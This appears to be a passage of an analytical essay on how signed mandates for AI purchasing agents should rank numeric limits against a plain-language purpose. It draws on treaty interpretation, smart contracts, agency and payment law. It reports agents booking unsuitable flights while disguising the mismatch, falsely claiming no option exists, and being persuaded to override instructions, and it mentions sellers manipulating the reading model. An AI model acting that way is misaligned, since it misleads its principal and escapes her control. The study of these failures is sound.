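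Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if states have authenticated a treaty in several languages, every text has the same authority unless the treaty specifies or the parties agree that one prevails when they differ. Interpreters presume that a term means the same in each language. If the ordinary methods of interpretation don't remove a difference in meaning between the texts, interpreters adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in view of the treaty's object and purpose.

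In the *LaGrand* case (2001), the International Court of Justice resolved a disagreement between the English and French texts of its founding statute. The court had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution of a German national while the court considered Germany's complaint, but Arizona executed him anyway. Whether the order was binding depended on the statute. The English text referred to measures that "ought to be taken", which could be mere advice, and the French to measures that "doivent être prises", which sounds like a command. The court held that such orders are binding because the statute's purpose is to let it settle disputes, which it could not do if a party were free to destroy the subject of a dispute first.

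States accept treaty texts in different languages as equal because each state negotiates and ratifies a text it can read. A fixed ranking would subordinate one government's text to another's. The parties also have time to resolve differences between the texts, and usually no merchant needs a quick answer.

Ana's limits and her sentence mostly do not state the same terms, so there is no reason to presume that they have the same meaning. The presumption makes sense where the agent has translated part of her sentence into fields, such as by turning "direct flight to Lisbon" into a list of flight codes. If the list included a connecting flight, an adjudicator could treat the difference as a translation error and ask what Ana wanted to achieve. The comparison with treaties is limited, however, because the list came from the sentence, while the texts of a treaty have equal standing. Under article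 33, a translation that the parties never authenticated is an authentic text only if the treaty or the parties make it one. That rule does not exclude the list, because Ana signed it as well as the sentence, although she probably understood only the sentence.

### Contracts written partly in code

A *smart contract* is a program, usually on a blockchain, that moves digital assets when certain conditions are met. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) distinguishes agreements in prose that code carries out, agreements wholly in code, and hybrids with some obligations in prose and others in code. A commentary on JD Supra gives the example of bad-weather insurance for an ice-cream van, where the program pays 0.3 bitcoin if more than half a millimetre of rain an hour falls for over two hours between nine and five on a summer weekend or bank holiday. Suppose the policy also says in prose that it covers days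 ruined by rain, and a violent storm floods the park for 90 minutes. The prose seems to require a payment that the code does not make.

The *Ricardian contract* is designed to avoid such problems by keeping everything in one document. In *The Ricardian Contract*, Grigg describes how he and Gary Howland developed it for trading bonds over the internet. A bond may have to provide for a hostile takeover of its issuer, and Grigg argues that a few database fields cannot hold terms like that. So the issuer writes a text file that people can read like a paper contract and programs can search for tagged values such as the currency. The issuer signs the file, and every transaction record includes the file's hash.

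The hash protects holders against what Grigg calls "frog-boiling", in which the stronger party changes the terms little by little. It also ties each payment to the full contract, since the hash is meaningless without the document. Grigg wants this document to be "the beginning and the end of the discussion". The hash settles which document governs, but not which part prevails when two parts conflict. If a tag gave the interest rate as 5% and a sentence gave it as 6%, the same hash would cover both, and Grigg's definition does not rank them. A program reading the tag would pay 5%, and a court would have to decide whether the holder was owed more.

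This is the closest in form to a hybrid mandate, because both are a single signed text with one part for programs and another for people. They differ mainly in who writes them. An issuer writes both parts of the contract and offers it to many holders, who can only accept or decline, so there is a case for reading any contradiction against the issuer. Ana, by contrast, signs the mandate herself and may have written some of it.

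The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, ranked code above prose. *Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) puts its source code at only about 900 lines. *The Limits of Code Deference* (Hinkes, 2021) quotes the fund's terms, which placed the agreement in the code at a particular blockchain address and said that no other document could modify it or add obligations. The terms described any explanations as "merely offered for educational purposes". The fund raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. In June, someone used a flaw in the code to move roughly a third of the fund's ether out of its main account. Under the terms alone, one could argue that the attacker had only done what the agreement allowed. Most of Ethereum's users did not accept that, and in July they adopted a change to the blockchain that let investors recover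 their money.

There were practical reasons for the ranking. Hinkes explains that participants in such ventures rely on the programs' results being final, often without knowing who is on the other side. A court order to freeze or reverse a transaction may be impossible to carry out, or may harm outsiders who depended on the transaction. But anyone could buy The DAO's tokens without clicking to accept its terms, so it was doubtful whether investors had agreed to the ranking. Hinkes thinks that, without major legal reform, no wording or code is likely to prevent every lawsuit over a program's result. Some later ventures don't treat every result as final. MetaCartel Ventures, for example, treats "exceptional" results as errors and sends them to an internal dispute procedure.

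A mandate resembles The DAO mainly in that its verifiers also act on what their code can evaluate, but its prose has a different role. The DAO's explanations described an existing program, so if the two disagreed, one could say that the explanations were wrong. Ana's sentence states what she wants, and the fields are supposed to help achieve it. If the fields allow a flight to Oslo, it is more natural to say that the fields are wrong.

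In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, considered contracts that mix code and prose. Its *Smart contracts* summarises its conclusion that existing law could accommodate them without a new statute. The Commission left the parties to decide whether code or prose takes precedence if they conflict. DLA Piper (2022) lists this among the points the Commission advised parties to consider, along with whether the code defines obligations or only performs them.

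A court has to know what the code means before it can find a conflict. The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) proposes asking what a "reasonable coder", a person who knows the programming language, would say the code appeared to instruct the computer to do. In its example, a program should transfer 10 ether from Bob to Alice every week, but an unforeseen upgrade to the language makes it transfer only five in week three. A reasonable coder can say that the code appeared to instruct the computer to transfer 10, so Alice can complain that it went wrong. She could never do so if the code meant whatever it did when it ran.

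CPB Law's *Smart contracts* quotes the contrary view that code has an effect but no meaning, so one can ask only whether it fits the prose around it. The Law Commission accepts something close to this for low-level code that no human can read, saying that such code means what it does. Fields like Ana's 400-dollar maximum are much easier to read than a program, so the reasonable-coder test would seldom add much. The test is less helpful if the dispute is about what Ana understood, because most people who sign mandates are not coders.

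### A form that a computer reads first

The Law Commission also discusses a tax case that is closer to a hybrid mandate than the blockchain disputes are. In *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Tooth* (UK Supreme Court, 2021), a taxpayer wanted to claim an employment-related loss, but a fault in the approved software prevented him from entering it in the right place. On the advice of the software's engineers, he put it in the boxes for partnership income and explained in a free-text space on the form that it was not a partnership loss.

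The Revenue later argued that the return contained a deliberate inaccuracy. Its computer, which was the first to read online returns, could read the boxes but not the explanations, so the Revenue said each box had to be interpreted by itself. The court unanimously disagreed. It read the return as a whole, found no inaccuracy, and held that the recipient's choice to use a computer could not change what an English document meant. Tax Journal's *Discovery assessments* quotes the judges' remark that the Revenue could not "have it both ways" by providing space for explanations and then relying on its computer's inability to read them.

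This suggests that a sentence can have legal meaning even if the verifier's software ignores it. A company that gives Ana a box for her purpose but processes only the numbers is much like the Revenue. But the taxpayer's explanation clarified what was in the boxes, so the court did not have to choose between two valid instructions. And no outsider like Ana's airline had relied on the boxes without seeing the explanation. The court also excluded documents in "computer language" from its reasoning, and the Law Commission agrees that code can mean one thing to a human reader and another to the machine.

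Automated results can still stand, sometimes because the written terms support them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency exchange's software, after a fault, executed trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed them the next day. Singapore's highest court held that the reversal breached the contract, because the exchange's written terms made completed orders irreversible.

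As adopted in 2023, the European Union's Data Act puts the prose first in one narrow area by requiring smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to be consistent with the terms of those agreements. In 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting this requirement along with the Act's other rules on smart contracts. Even as adopted, the Act would not settle how a court should rank two parts of a single agreement when each contains its own terms.

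### Deliberate choice and the ability to check

Most of these rankings favour either the part that the parties chose most deliberately, such as handwriting or a negotiated clause, or the only part that the checking party can test, such as the documentary requirements in a letter of credit. Treaties fit neither pattern, because every text is deliberate and nobody has to check one in a hurry, so the texts can be reconciled by their purpose.

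The two reasons suit different decisions. An adjudicator wants to know what the parties agreed and has time to look for evidence of deliberate choice. A verifier has to act immediately on what it has been given, and cannot find out whether Ana thought harder about the 400 dollars or about the word "direct". The parts of a document can therefore rank one way for the party that pays and another way for the court that later divides the loss, as in the example of the buyer with the cardboard boxes.

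In many agreements the exact terms are also the ones the parties thought about most, so the two reasons favor the same terms. In a hybrid mandate they can easily conflict. If Ana typed her sentence with care and accepted the app's default for the price, the airline is least able to test the part she chose most deliberately.

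## Which part governs when the limits and the purpose conflict

If Ana's sentence and her limits conflict over a flight, her agent needs a precedence rule it can apply immediately, because it may have only minutes before the fare sells out. A court can take months to decide whether she cared more about the price or about flying direct.

### Four kinds of conflict

Let N be the set of actions that the structured limits allow, and R the set that a given reader takes the purpose text to allow. The limits and the text conflict over a flight if it belongs to one set but not the other. In each of the following variants of Ana's mandate, the maximum in the field is 400 dollars and every flight is on a permitted airline:

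- the text is narrower than the field: Ana asks for a direct flight "under 300 dollars", and the agent finds one for 350
- the text is wider than the field: she allows "up to 450 if it is direct", and the agent finds a direct flight for 430
- no offer satisfies both: she asks for a direct flight, but those cost 430, and the only flights under 400 stop in Madrid and cost 380
- the purpose has failed: the organisers cancel the conference, and the agent then finds a direct flight for 340

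Before Ana signs, an app could detect that her sentence gives 300 or 450 while the field is set to 400, but it couldn't detect conflicts that arise later, such as direct flights costing 430 next month or the organisers cancelling. Careful drafting therefore can't remove the need for a precedence rule.

Some apparent conflicts disappear on a closer reading. "Under 300 dollars" could refer to the fare alone, and the 400 dollars to the fare plus a bag. A 290-dollar ticket with a 45-dollar bag would then satisfy both. The 350-dollar flight would still be too expensive.

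Whether the cancellation creates a conflict depends on the reader. For a reader who knows about it and treats "for the conference" as a condition, R no longer contains any flight. A reader who doesn't know about it, or who takes the phrase as background, will still think the text allows the 340-dollar flight.

A reader also has to decide which of Ana's words are requirements. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents that act on their own initiative, separates hard constraints, which determine what an agent may do, from preferences, which help it choose among permitted actions. Ana's sentence mixes the two without marking them. "Lisbon" is clearly a requirement, but "direct" might only be a preference. If so, the Madrid flight is in R and there is no conflict.

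### Four precedence rules

A mandate could adopt any of these rules:

- limits alone govern: the agent may buy any flight in N
- both must be satisfied: it may buy only flights in both N and R, written N ∩ R
- the text may widen the limits: it may buy any flight in N or R, written N ∪ R
- act when both agree, otherwise ask: it buys a flight that is in both sets, rejects one that is in neither, and asks Ana about one that is in only one

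The table shows how they apply to the flights above, assuming that "direct" is a requirement, that the reader knows about the cancellation and treats the conference as a condition, and that 430 dollars counts as cheap in a week when no direct flight costs less.

| Conflict | Flight | Allowed by | Limits alone | Both required | Text may widen | Ask if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text narrower | direct, 350 dollars | limits | buy | reject | buy | ask |
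| Text wider | direct, 430 dollars | text | reject | reject | buy | ask |
| No offer satisfies both | via Madrid, 380 dollars | limits | buy | reject | buy | ask |
| No offer satisfies both | direct, 430 dollars | text | reject | reject | buy | ask |
| Purpose failed | direct, 340 dollars | limits | buy | reject | buy | ask |

When only one part of the mandate allows a flight, the agent will always reject it if both parts must allow it, and always buy it if the text can widen the limits. Neither result is right every time. Ana would want the agent to reject the flight to a cancelled conference, but she would probably want it to buy the 430-dollar flight if she had written "up to 450 if it is direct".

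### If the limits alone govern

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, adopts this rule for automatic checks. A request can contain both ordinary language and structured fields. The fields are authoritative when a machine evaluates the request, and the system keeps the original language as evidence. If the software infers a limit, it records the limit's source and a confidence level. That would help an adjudicator find out whether Ana chose the 400 dollars or the app supplied it.

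Under this rule, Ana knows before signing the most she can spend, and nobody has to trust the agent's account of what she wanted.

A purchase can satisfy every limit and still be useless. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all of a user's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Users wouldn't think to put that condition in a field, but a reader who knew the ticket was for travelling would probably infer it.

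The cancelled conference is a harder case for the rule, because Ana did state why she was travelling. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. If the company that runs Ana's agent is legally her agent and has received the organisers' cancellation email, it can't justify the purchase by pointing out that the price of 340 was below the limit of 400. Section 8.09 also requires an agent to follow all of the principal's lawful instructions, and some of Ana's are in the purpose text.

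In its guide to a United Nations model law on automated contracting, UNCITRAL explains that software code does not always express a contract's terms. Often the code only carries out a contract whose terms are elsewhere. Ana's fields could have the same role.

Even if the limits alone decide what the agent may buy, it still has to be honest about the result. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes four responses to a request whose constraints cannot all be met. In Ana's case, the agent could tell her that there is no direct flight under 400 dollars, or tell her this and offer the Madrid flight. It could also book the Madrid flight without mentioning the problem, or book it and make it look as if it had met her request. The limits permit the same ticket in the last three cases, but Ana can refuse it only if the agent offers it before booking.

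The classification also requires whoever judges the agent to check independently whether the constraints can all be met together, because an agent might report that no suitable flight exists when it simply stopped searching too early.

### If both must be satisfied

Under this rule, the text can only reduce what the agent may do. Every flight in N ∩ R is also in N, so no reading of Ana's sentence can authorise a ticket above 400 dollars. If a hostile seller gets the reading model to classify a flight to Porto as a flight to Lisbon, Ana may lose up to 400 dollars. She could lose the same amount if the limits alone governed.

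*Mandato* applies a similar principle when one agent delegates to another. The second agent's permissions must fall within the first agent's, and a purchase that needed a person's confirmation must still need it after the delegation. A mistake in the delegation can therefore withhold authority from the second agent, but can't give it more than the first agent had.

Someone's reading of the sentence has to count, and it is difficult to choose whose. If the airline reads it, it has an interest in finding that its own flight complies. If the agent reads it, the agent is judging its own choice, and the airline has to trust the result. An independent reader avoids both problems, but someone has to pay for one, and that reader can still disagree with Ana.

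Adding readers makes purchases less likely. Suppose each of three readers would accept a borderline flight 70% of the time. If they decide independently, all three accept it only 34% of the time (0.7³). Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be higher, but each extra reader can only remove flights from the permitted set.

A strict reader has a similar effect. *ContextCov* (2026) turns written instructions for coding agents into checks that software can enforce, and it resolves unclear instructions in favour of blocking. For example, given the instruction "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing software packages), it blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project, although a person might read the instruction more narrowly. *ContextCov* accepts that this will block some harmless actions, because a developer can rewrite the instruction or add an exception,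 whereas missed violations can accumulate unnoticed.

That is a sensible choice when a developer is available and the blocked action can wait. But Ana may be asleep when the agent rejects the last direct flight, and by morning she may have no way to reach the conference. Strictness is easier to defend for a non-refundable ticket than for one she can cancel for free.

### If the text may widen the limits

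The argument for this rule is that Ana wrote "up to 450 if it is direct" and presumably meant it. Her sentence looks like a specific exception to a general limit, and courts often let specific terms prevail over general ones. The case for following her sentence is stronger if the app supplied the 400 limit as a default.

Taken literally, though, the rule removes limits she never meant to give up. Her sentence doesn't mention airlines, so someone who reads only the text will take it to allow a flight on any airline. Such a flight is then in N ∪ R, and her list of two permitted airlines has no effect. A more careful rule would let the text lift only limits it explicitly addresses. The price could then rise to 450 dollars for a direct flight, but the agent would still have to use a permitted airline and buy before the mandate expired.

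Even the careful version makes the maximum price depend on how the text is interpreted. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes enforcing hard constraints outside the learned model and changing them only with explicit approval, which would rule out that dependence. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case that supports such caution. An agent had instructions to "be resourceful" and not to install a particular tool, but after someone forwarded it ordinary content that made acting seem attractive, it treated the first instruction as overriding the second. A seller could try much harder to influence Ana's agent, for example by describing an expensive ticket as exactly what conference travellers need.

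Ana can get the same flexibility without letting the text raise a limit. She could set the field to 450 dollars, the most she would ever pay, and write "no more than 400 unless it is direct". The text then narrows the field. Under the rule that a purchase must satisfy both, the agent may buy the direct flight at 430 but not a connecting flight at that price. More generally, a principal can set each limit at the most she would accept in any case and use the text to restrict the other cases.

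This means Ana could now pay up to 450 dollars for a flight through Madrid if a reader makes a mistake or if verifiers check only the field. But she chose to accept that risk, and the amount is capped.

### If the agent asks when the two disagree

*User as Code* (2026), which stores an assistant's information about its user as program code, illustrates this rule. In its example, Jessica Thompson wants to send her mother 15,000 dollars. Her mother and her husband each give the agent a different bank. A program compares pending transfers with the same recipient, amount and purpose, and detects that their destinations differ. The agent then blocks the transfer and asks Jessica which bank is right. Without this check, it might have followed whichever instruction it received last.

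Asking works well there because Jessica can answer and the gift can probably wait a day. It also lets her supply a fact that the agent couldn't get from either instruction. Asking is the best response to the cancelled conference for the same reason. Ana may want the agent to stop looking, or she may have decided to take a holiday in Lisbon anyway.

The question should state the conflict. "Approve flight for 380 dollars?" doesn't tell Ana that the flight isn't direct, which is what she needs to know. In *Mandato*'s design, the person who has to confirm an action sees it beside the part of the mandate that triggered the question. *Mandato* describes a plan to measure how long people take to answer and how often they abandon the request.

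Her answer also needs the right form. If she replies "yes, take the direct one" about the 430-dollar flight, the agent has her permission, but the card network still has a signed limit of 400 dollars, so the payment will fail unless she signs a new limit or approves the finished purchase herself. For the Madrid flight, which is within the limits, an ordinary reply may be enough for the agent, though a signed reply would be better evidence if she later denied agreeing.

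Frequent questions defeat the point of delegating. Goodwin concludes that asking users to review a merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce risk more effectively but make the product less attractive. The firm recommends pausing for higher-risk transactions, such as those with unusual merchants or amounts. A conflict between the text and the limits seems an equally good reason to pause.

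If Ana doesn't reply before the offer expires, the agent has to buy or let the flight go. The fourth rule therefore needs one of the others as a fallback. Letting the flight go is safer for her money, but it can be expensive in other ways. Suppose that losing a flight she wanted would cost her 600 dollars in conference fees and a later fare, while buying one she didn't want would waste 380. If p is the probability that she would want the flight, buying has the lower expected cost when

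600p > 380(1 − p),

that is, when p is above about 39%. An agent that followed this calculation would sometimes buy a ticket it expected her to reject. It would also have to guess both costs and the probability, and a commission could bias those guesses.

It would be better for Ana to choose the fallback when she signs, in a field that code can check. If she doesn't, the safest default for a non-refundable ticket is to require that it meet both the limits and the purpose. If the agent can get her money back in full, it could instead buy a ticket within the limits and ask her afterwards, but the company would need to make sure it could cancel in time.

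### What the company owes Ana and what the airline may rely on

The rules so far concern what the agent should do for Ana. If it chooses wrongly, the airline may still be entitled to her money. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem*, a law firm's discussion of buying through agents, points out that an authenticated transaction is not necessarily authorised in the sense that matters in a later dispute. But a purchase that the agent had no permission to make can still bind its principal.

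The Restatement explains this through *apparent authority*. Under section 2.03, an agent can bind a principal to a third party who reasonably believes that the agent has authority, if that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated. Suppose the airline receives Ana's signed limits but not her sentence, and sells the agent the 380-dollar flight through Madrid. Ana probably has to pay for the ticket, because the airline's belief is reasonable and comes from a record she signed. The company disobeyed her by buying the ticket, so her remedy is against the company.

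Apparent authority can also continue after the purpose fails. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority. An airline that doesn't know the conference was cancelled can therefore still rely on the mandate after the company's actual authority has ended, although the company's purchase is still a breach.

If the airline also receives Ana's signed sentence asking for a direct flight, it can hardly claim to believe that she wanted a connecting one. Sending the text to every merchant would therefore protect Ana, but it would weaken the merchants' right to rely on the limits. A format can reduce the uncertainty by stating that merchants need to check only the fields. If Ana had agreed to that rule, she might owe the airline for the Madrid flight even if her sentence was in the file.

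If the flight costs more than the limit, however, the agent's statement that Ana will pay 430 dollars is poor evidence of apparent authority, because the record she signed gives 400. The airline has a better argument if it has also read "up to 450 if it is direct" in the text she signed, but then it can see the conflict and could have asked for her approval.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that apparent authority may be important for agents that make transactions because third parties often don't know the user's actual instructions and rely on what they see from the agent. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes that courts had not yet applied these common-law principles to autonomous AI systems, so a court might not follow the Restatement here.

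UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), the template that the guide explains, reaches a similar result in another way. Unless the parties have agreed on a procedure, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution. Article 8, which countries can choose to include, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

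Under article 8, an airline that saw only Ana's limits could keep the fare for the Madrid flight, because it had no reason to know that she expected a direct flight. An airline that had read her sentence would have a weaker claim to the fare. Ana would also have to show that she could not reasonably have expected the agent to book a connection, which might be difficult if the app had warned her that the agent sometimes books them.

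Whether an action is "unexpected" can depend on the same choice between precedence rules. *Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted, offers businesses three definitions. Under one, an action is unexpected if it falls outside the "parameters or purposes" in the contract. Under another, it is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, and under the third, if it deviates from the "parameters or objectives" that the user set.

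If businesses used the last definition for a purchase like Ana's, the Madrid flight would comply with her parameters but not with her objective. The word "or" in the definition makes it unclear whether the flight would be an unexpected outcome. If deviating from either is enough, the flight is unexpected, as it would be under the rule that requires an action to satisfy both. If an action must deviate from both, the flight doesn't count as unexpected because it complies with her parameters, which are also sufficient under N ∪ R. The first reading seems more natural, but businesses that use the draft should state which one they mean.

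Ana also has a relationship with her bank, which payment law governs. Goodwin considers this part of US law largely settled. Under the federal rules on electronic transfers, a payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave her credentials to an agent, even if the agent exceeded her instructions. Under the credit card rules, a payment is authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Those rules also let a cardholder dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears that loss.

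Other commentators are less certain. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* states that Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, offers no clear framework for an agent that exceeds or misinterprets its instructions. For the UK, Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that a payment is authorised only if the payer has given informed consent in the form agreed with the payment provider. A signed mandate also differs from a password Ana hands over, because the bank or card network may have received her limits. If either let a $430 payment through despite a $400 limit, Ana could point to its failure to check the limit.

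The purpose text still matters in Ana's claim against the company, even if the airline and the bank were entitled to ignore it. Visa's rules, as Goodwin describes them, require a company that offers agentic payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match its scope and keep records. Complying will probably protect the company from the network's fines, but customers can still claim that its agent exceeded its authority. Goodwin expects those disputes to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

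### When the number is the mistake

All four rules treat the limits as what Ana chose, but she may have mistyped one. Suppose she means to enter 400 but types 4000. Her signature then covers a limit of 4,000 dollars, and N includes a business-class ticket for 1,200 dollars.

Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, call a mistake "out by 10" if the number a machine acts on is at least ten times too large or too small. In a case they cite, an infusion pump delivered a drug at 68 millilitres an hour when the order was for 6.8, and the patient died the next day. Investigators found that the pump's decimal point key needed more force than the digit keys, so a nurse could easily think she had pressed it when the pump had not registered it.

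There are no clear data on how often people make such mistakes. Thimbleby and Cairns explain that medical devices usually log the number they acted on, not the keys someone pressed. As evidence, a signed mandate has the same weakness. It shows that the limit was 4,000, but not whether Ana chose it, mistyped it or accepted a number the app got wrong.

In their simulations, software that rejected malformed numbers, such as one with two decimal points, roughly halved the probability of out-by-10 errors. This wouldn't have helped Ana, because 4000 is a well-formed number. The app would need to compare the number with something, such as current fares of 210 to 395 dollars or the sentence she wrote.

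If the limits alone govern, the agent may buy the 1,200-dollar ticket. If the purchase must also fit her sentence, the agent has to reject the ticket, because no sensible reader would call it cheap. Her sentence can then rule out a purchase that the numeric limit allows, which is a good reason not to let the limits override the text in every case.

A possible typo is not a good reason to let the text raise a limit. Suppose Ana typed 40 instead of 400. No flight is within her limit, so the agent buys nothing under either of those rules. She loses time and perhaps the trip, but the agent can notice that a 40-dollar limit makes the task impossible and ask her about it. If the text could override the number, the agent could correct the typo without asking, but it could also raise a low limit that she had set on purpose.

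The text is a useful check only if it doesn't come from the same mistake. If the app copies 4000 from the field into a sentence, the two parts agree and both are wrong. Live Science's *12 Ways to Prevent 'Fat Fingers'* reports a study in which people who checked their entries by eye made 2,958% more errors than people who entered the data twice. Having Ana type or say the amount again should therefore catch more slips than showing her "4,000 dollars" to confirm.

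The law gives some relief for such errors. Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, a state version of a uniform US law on electronic transactions, covers individuals who make an error while dealing with another person's automated system. An individual can avoid the effect of the error if the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the error, she must promptly report it and take reasonable steps to return what she received, and she must not have benefited from what she received. The parties cannot waive this protection by contract.

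Ana might use that rule against the company, since she typed the number into its app. But a confirmation screen would normally count as an opportunity to correct the error, so she could lose the protection by approving 4,000 without noticing the extra zero. The rule fits the airline less well, because she made the error before the agent dealt with the airline. The ordinary law of mistake would then apply.

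A court would probably look at what Ana's conduct led the airline to believe, not at what she privately intended, as in the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), which legalguide.ie reprints in part. An airline that saw only a limit of 4,000 dollars could reasonably believe that Ana was willing to pay 1,200. That belief would be much harder to defend if the same record included her sentence asking for a ticket "under 400 dollars".

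## What else can be signed to narrow the meaning

If Ana's mandate contains both a mistyped limit of 4,000 dollars and the words "under 400 dollars", a reader can check one against the other. She could sign other additions for similar reasons, such as a definition of "direct" or the name of her conference. Each addition takes someone's time, reveals private information or reduces flexibility, so a mandate for a single plane ticket shouldn't include them all.

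### A read-back

A *read-back* is a restatement of the instruction that the agent shows the principal to approve before she signs. AP2 requires one when the user will be absent for the purchase. The agent must state its interpretation of what to buy, and the user must approve it and authenticate herself, for example with a fingerprint, to confirm that the agent may go ahead without her.

A read-back is useful only if it rewords the unclear parts. If the agent shows Ana "You want to be back by the weekend", she will agree, and the misunderstanding will remain. If it shows her "I may book a return flight that lands as late as Sunday evening, 16 May", she will think of the family lunch and object. The approved wording would also be good evidence of how the agent understood her, if someone signs it or stores it with the mandate.

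But a read-back can't settle a point it leaves out, and it protects Ana only if she reads it. Most experiments on whether people notice errors in such confirmations concern elections. Some voting machines print a paper ballot from the choices a voter makes on a touchscreen, and a hacked machine could print different choices. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, researchers modified real machines to do this and had 241 people vote on them. Only 40% of the participants reviewed the printout, and voters missed more than 93% of the errors, according to MIT Technology Review's *New secure voting machines are still vulnerable* (2020).

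Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, separated people who didn't look at the printout from people who looked but missed the altered votes. Of their 108 participants, 25 examined the printout, and 19 of them noticed at least one altered vote. With reminders on the screen and from the staff, 44% examined the printout, compared with 2% without them. Participants also examined short ballots more often, at 33% for ballots with five contests and 14% for those with forty.

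People who check their ballots carefully are very accurate. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, told 64 people to look for errors and let them keep the list of candidates they had been asked to vote for. The design implies 224 altered votes, and the participants missed three. They took 57 seconds on average to check five contests and 226 seconds to check forty, or roughly 6 to 11 seconds per contest. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study in a real polling place, where half the voters didn't inspect their ballots and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although there were 18 contests.

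The closest experiment to a purchase tested online bank transfers. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied systems in which a customer confirms each transfer through a second channel. Their simulated bank texted a code and the recipient's account number, and the researchers sometimes altered the account number. Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers* reports that the fraud succeeded in 21% of cases when at least five digits were wrong, and in 61% when only one was.

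Ana's task is harder in one respect, because the voters had a list and the bank customers had an account number, whereas she has to compare the read-back with what she wants, which she may not have worked out in detail. An agent can help by listing its assumptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested such lists on people checking an agent's finished work. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. The aquarium's website had a box to tick to claim residency. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, the agent assumed that the visitors did live in the state.

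In the last of their three studies, twelve people judged some answers with the agent's ordinary log and others with an interface that added requirements and assumptions. With the additions, they found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the share of correct judgements hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. People who missed an error were also more confident that they were right, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The sample is small, and reviewing an answer differs from approving an instruction in advance. Still, Ana may be more likely to approve a mistake if she sees it in a tidy list with green check marks.

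So the read-back should be short and ask Ana for the important details instead of offering them for approval. She has to think about her plans to answer "What is the latest time you can land at home?", but she can approve "Return by Sunday 16 May. OK?" without reading it.

### A structured version beside the original words

The agent can also translate Ana's sentence into fields and have her sign both. "By the weekend" might become "return flight lands by 10:00 on Saturday 15 May". Software can check the field, and an adjudicator can compare it with the sentence to find translation errors.

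The mandate must then state which version prevails. If the sentence always prevails, the fields settle little, because anyone can reopen the question of what "by the weekend" means. If the fields always prevail, a wrong airport code in the destination field sends Ana to Oslo. A better rule is that the fields settle whatever the sentence leaves unclear, but the agent has to ask if no fair reading of the sentence fits them. Suppose the sentence has fair readings R₁ and R₂, and N is the set of flights that the fields allow. The agent may then buy a flight in

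N ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂).

The Saturday morning flight passes because it is within the fields and fits "by the weekend" if that means "no later than the weekend". A flight to Oslo fails because no reading of "Lisbon" includes Oslo. This test is slightly more permissive than requiring the flight to satisfy whichever single reading later prevails, but Ana has little reason to complain because she approved the date in the field.

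*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives the structured version much more authority. A staff member signs a sequence of instructions in advance, each of which contains the hash of the next. The language model can draft plans, but a separate program releases one instruction at a time and blocks any action whose details don't match it. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. The design suits a company's monthly financial report, where the steps are known beforehand. Weng and colleagues exclude agents that explore freely and choose their own actions, and an agent searching for flights is closer to that kind.

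The main drawback is that whoever translates the sentence into fields has to interpret it. If the agent does this, Ana has to catch its errors, and the ballot studies found that people give such checks limited attention.

### Definitions fixed by a hash

Some words need more explanation than fits in a mandate. For airlines, for example, a "direct" flight can stop on the way if the flight number stays the same, but most travellers probably mean a non-stop flight by it. A travel company could publish a glossary and put the glossary's hash in every mandate. The company couldn't change the definition after Ana signed, and every reader would use the same one.

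Krausz (2026), in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, proposes something similar for the rules that decide whether an agent may act on a factual claim. Like Borthwick and Msebenzi's proposal, it is an individual Internet-Draft. Before the agent acts, a checking service issues a signed receipt. The receipt includes:

- a verdict on the claim, such as "supported" or "refuted"
- a confidence between 0 and 1
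- whether the claim survived attempts to undermine it
- the resulting decision, "act" or "halt"
- the identifier and hash of a *mapping document*, which contains the rules for getting from the first three items to the decision

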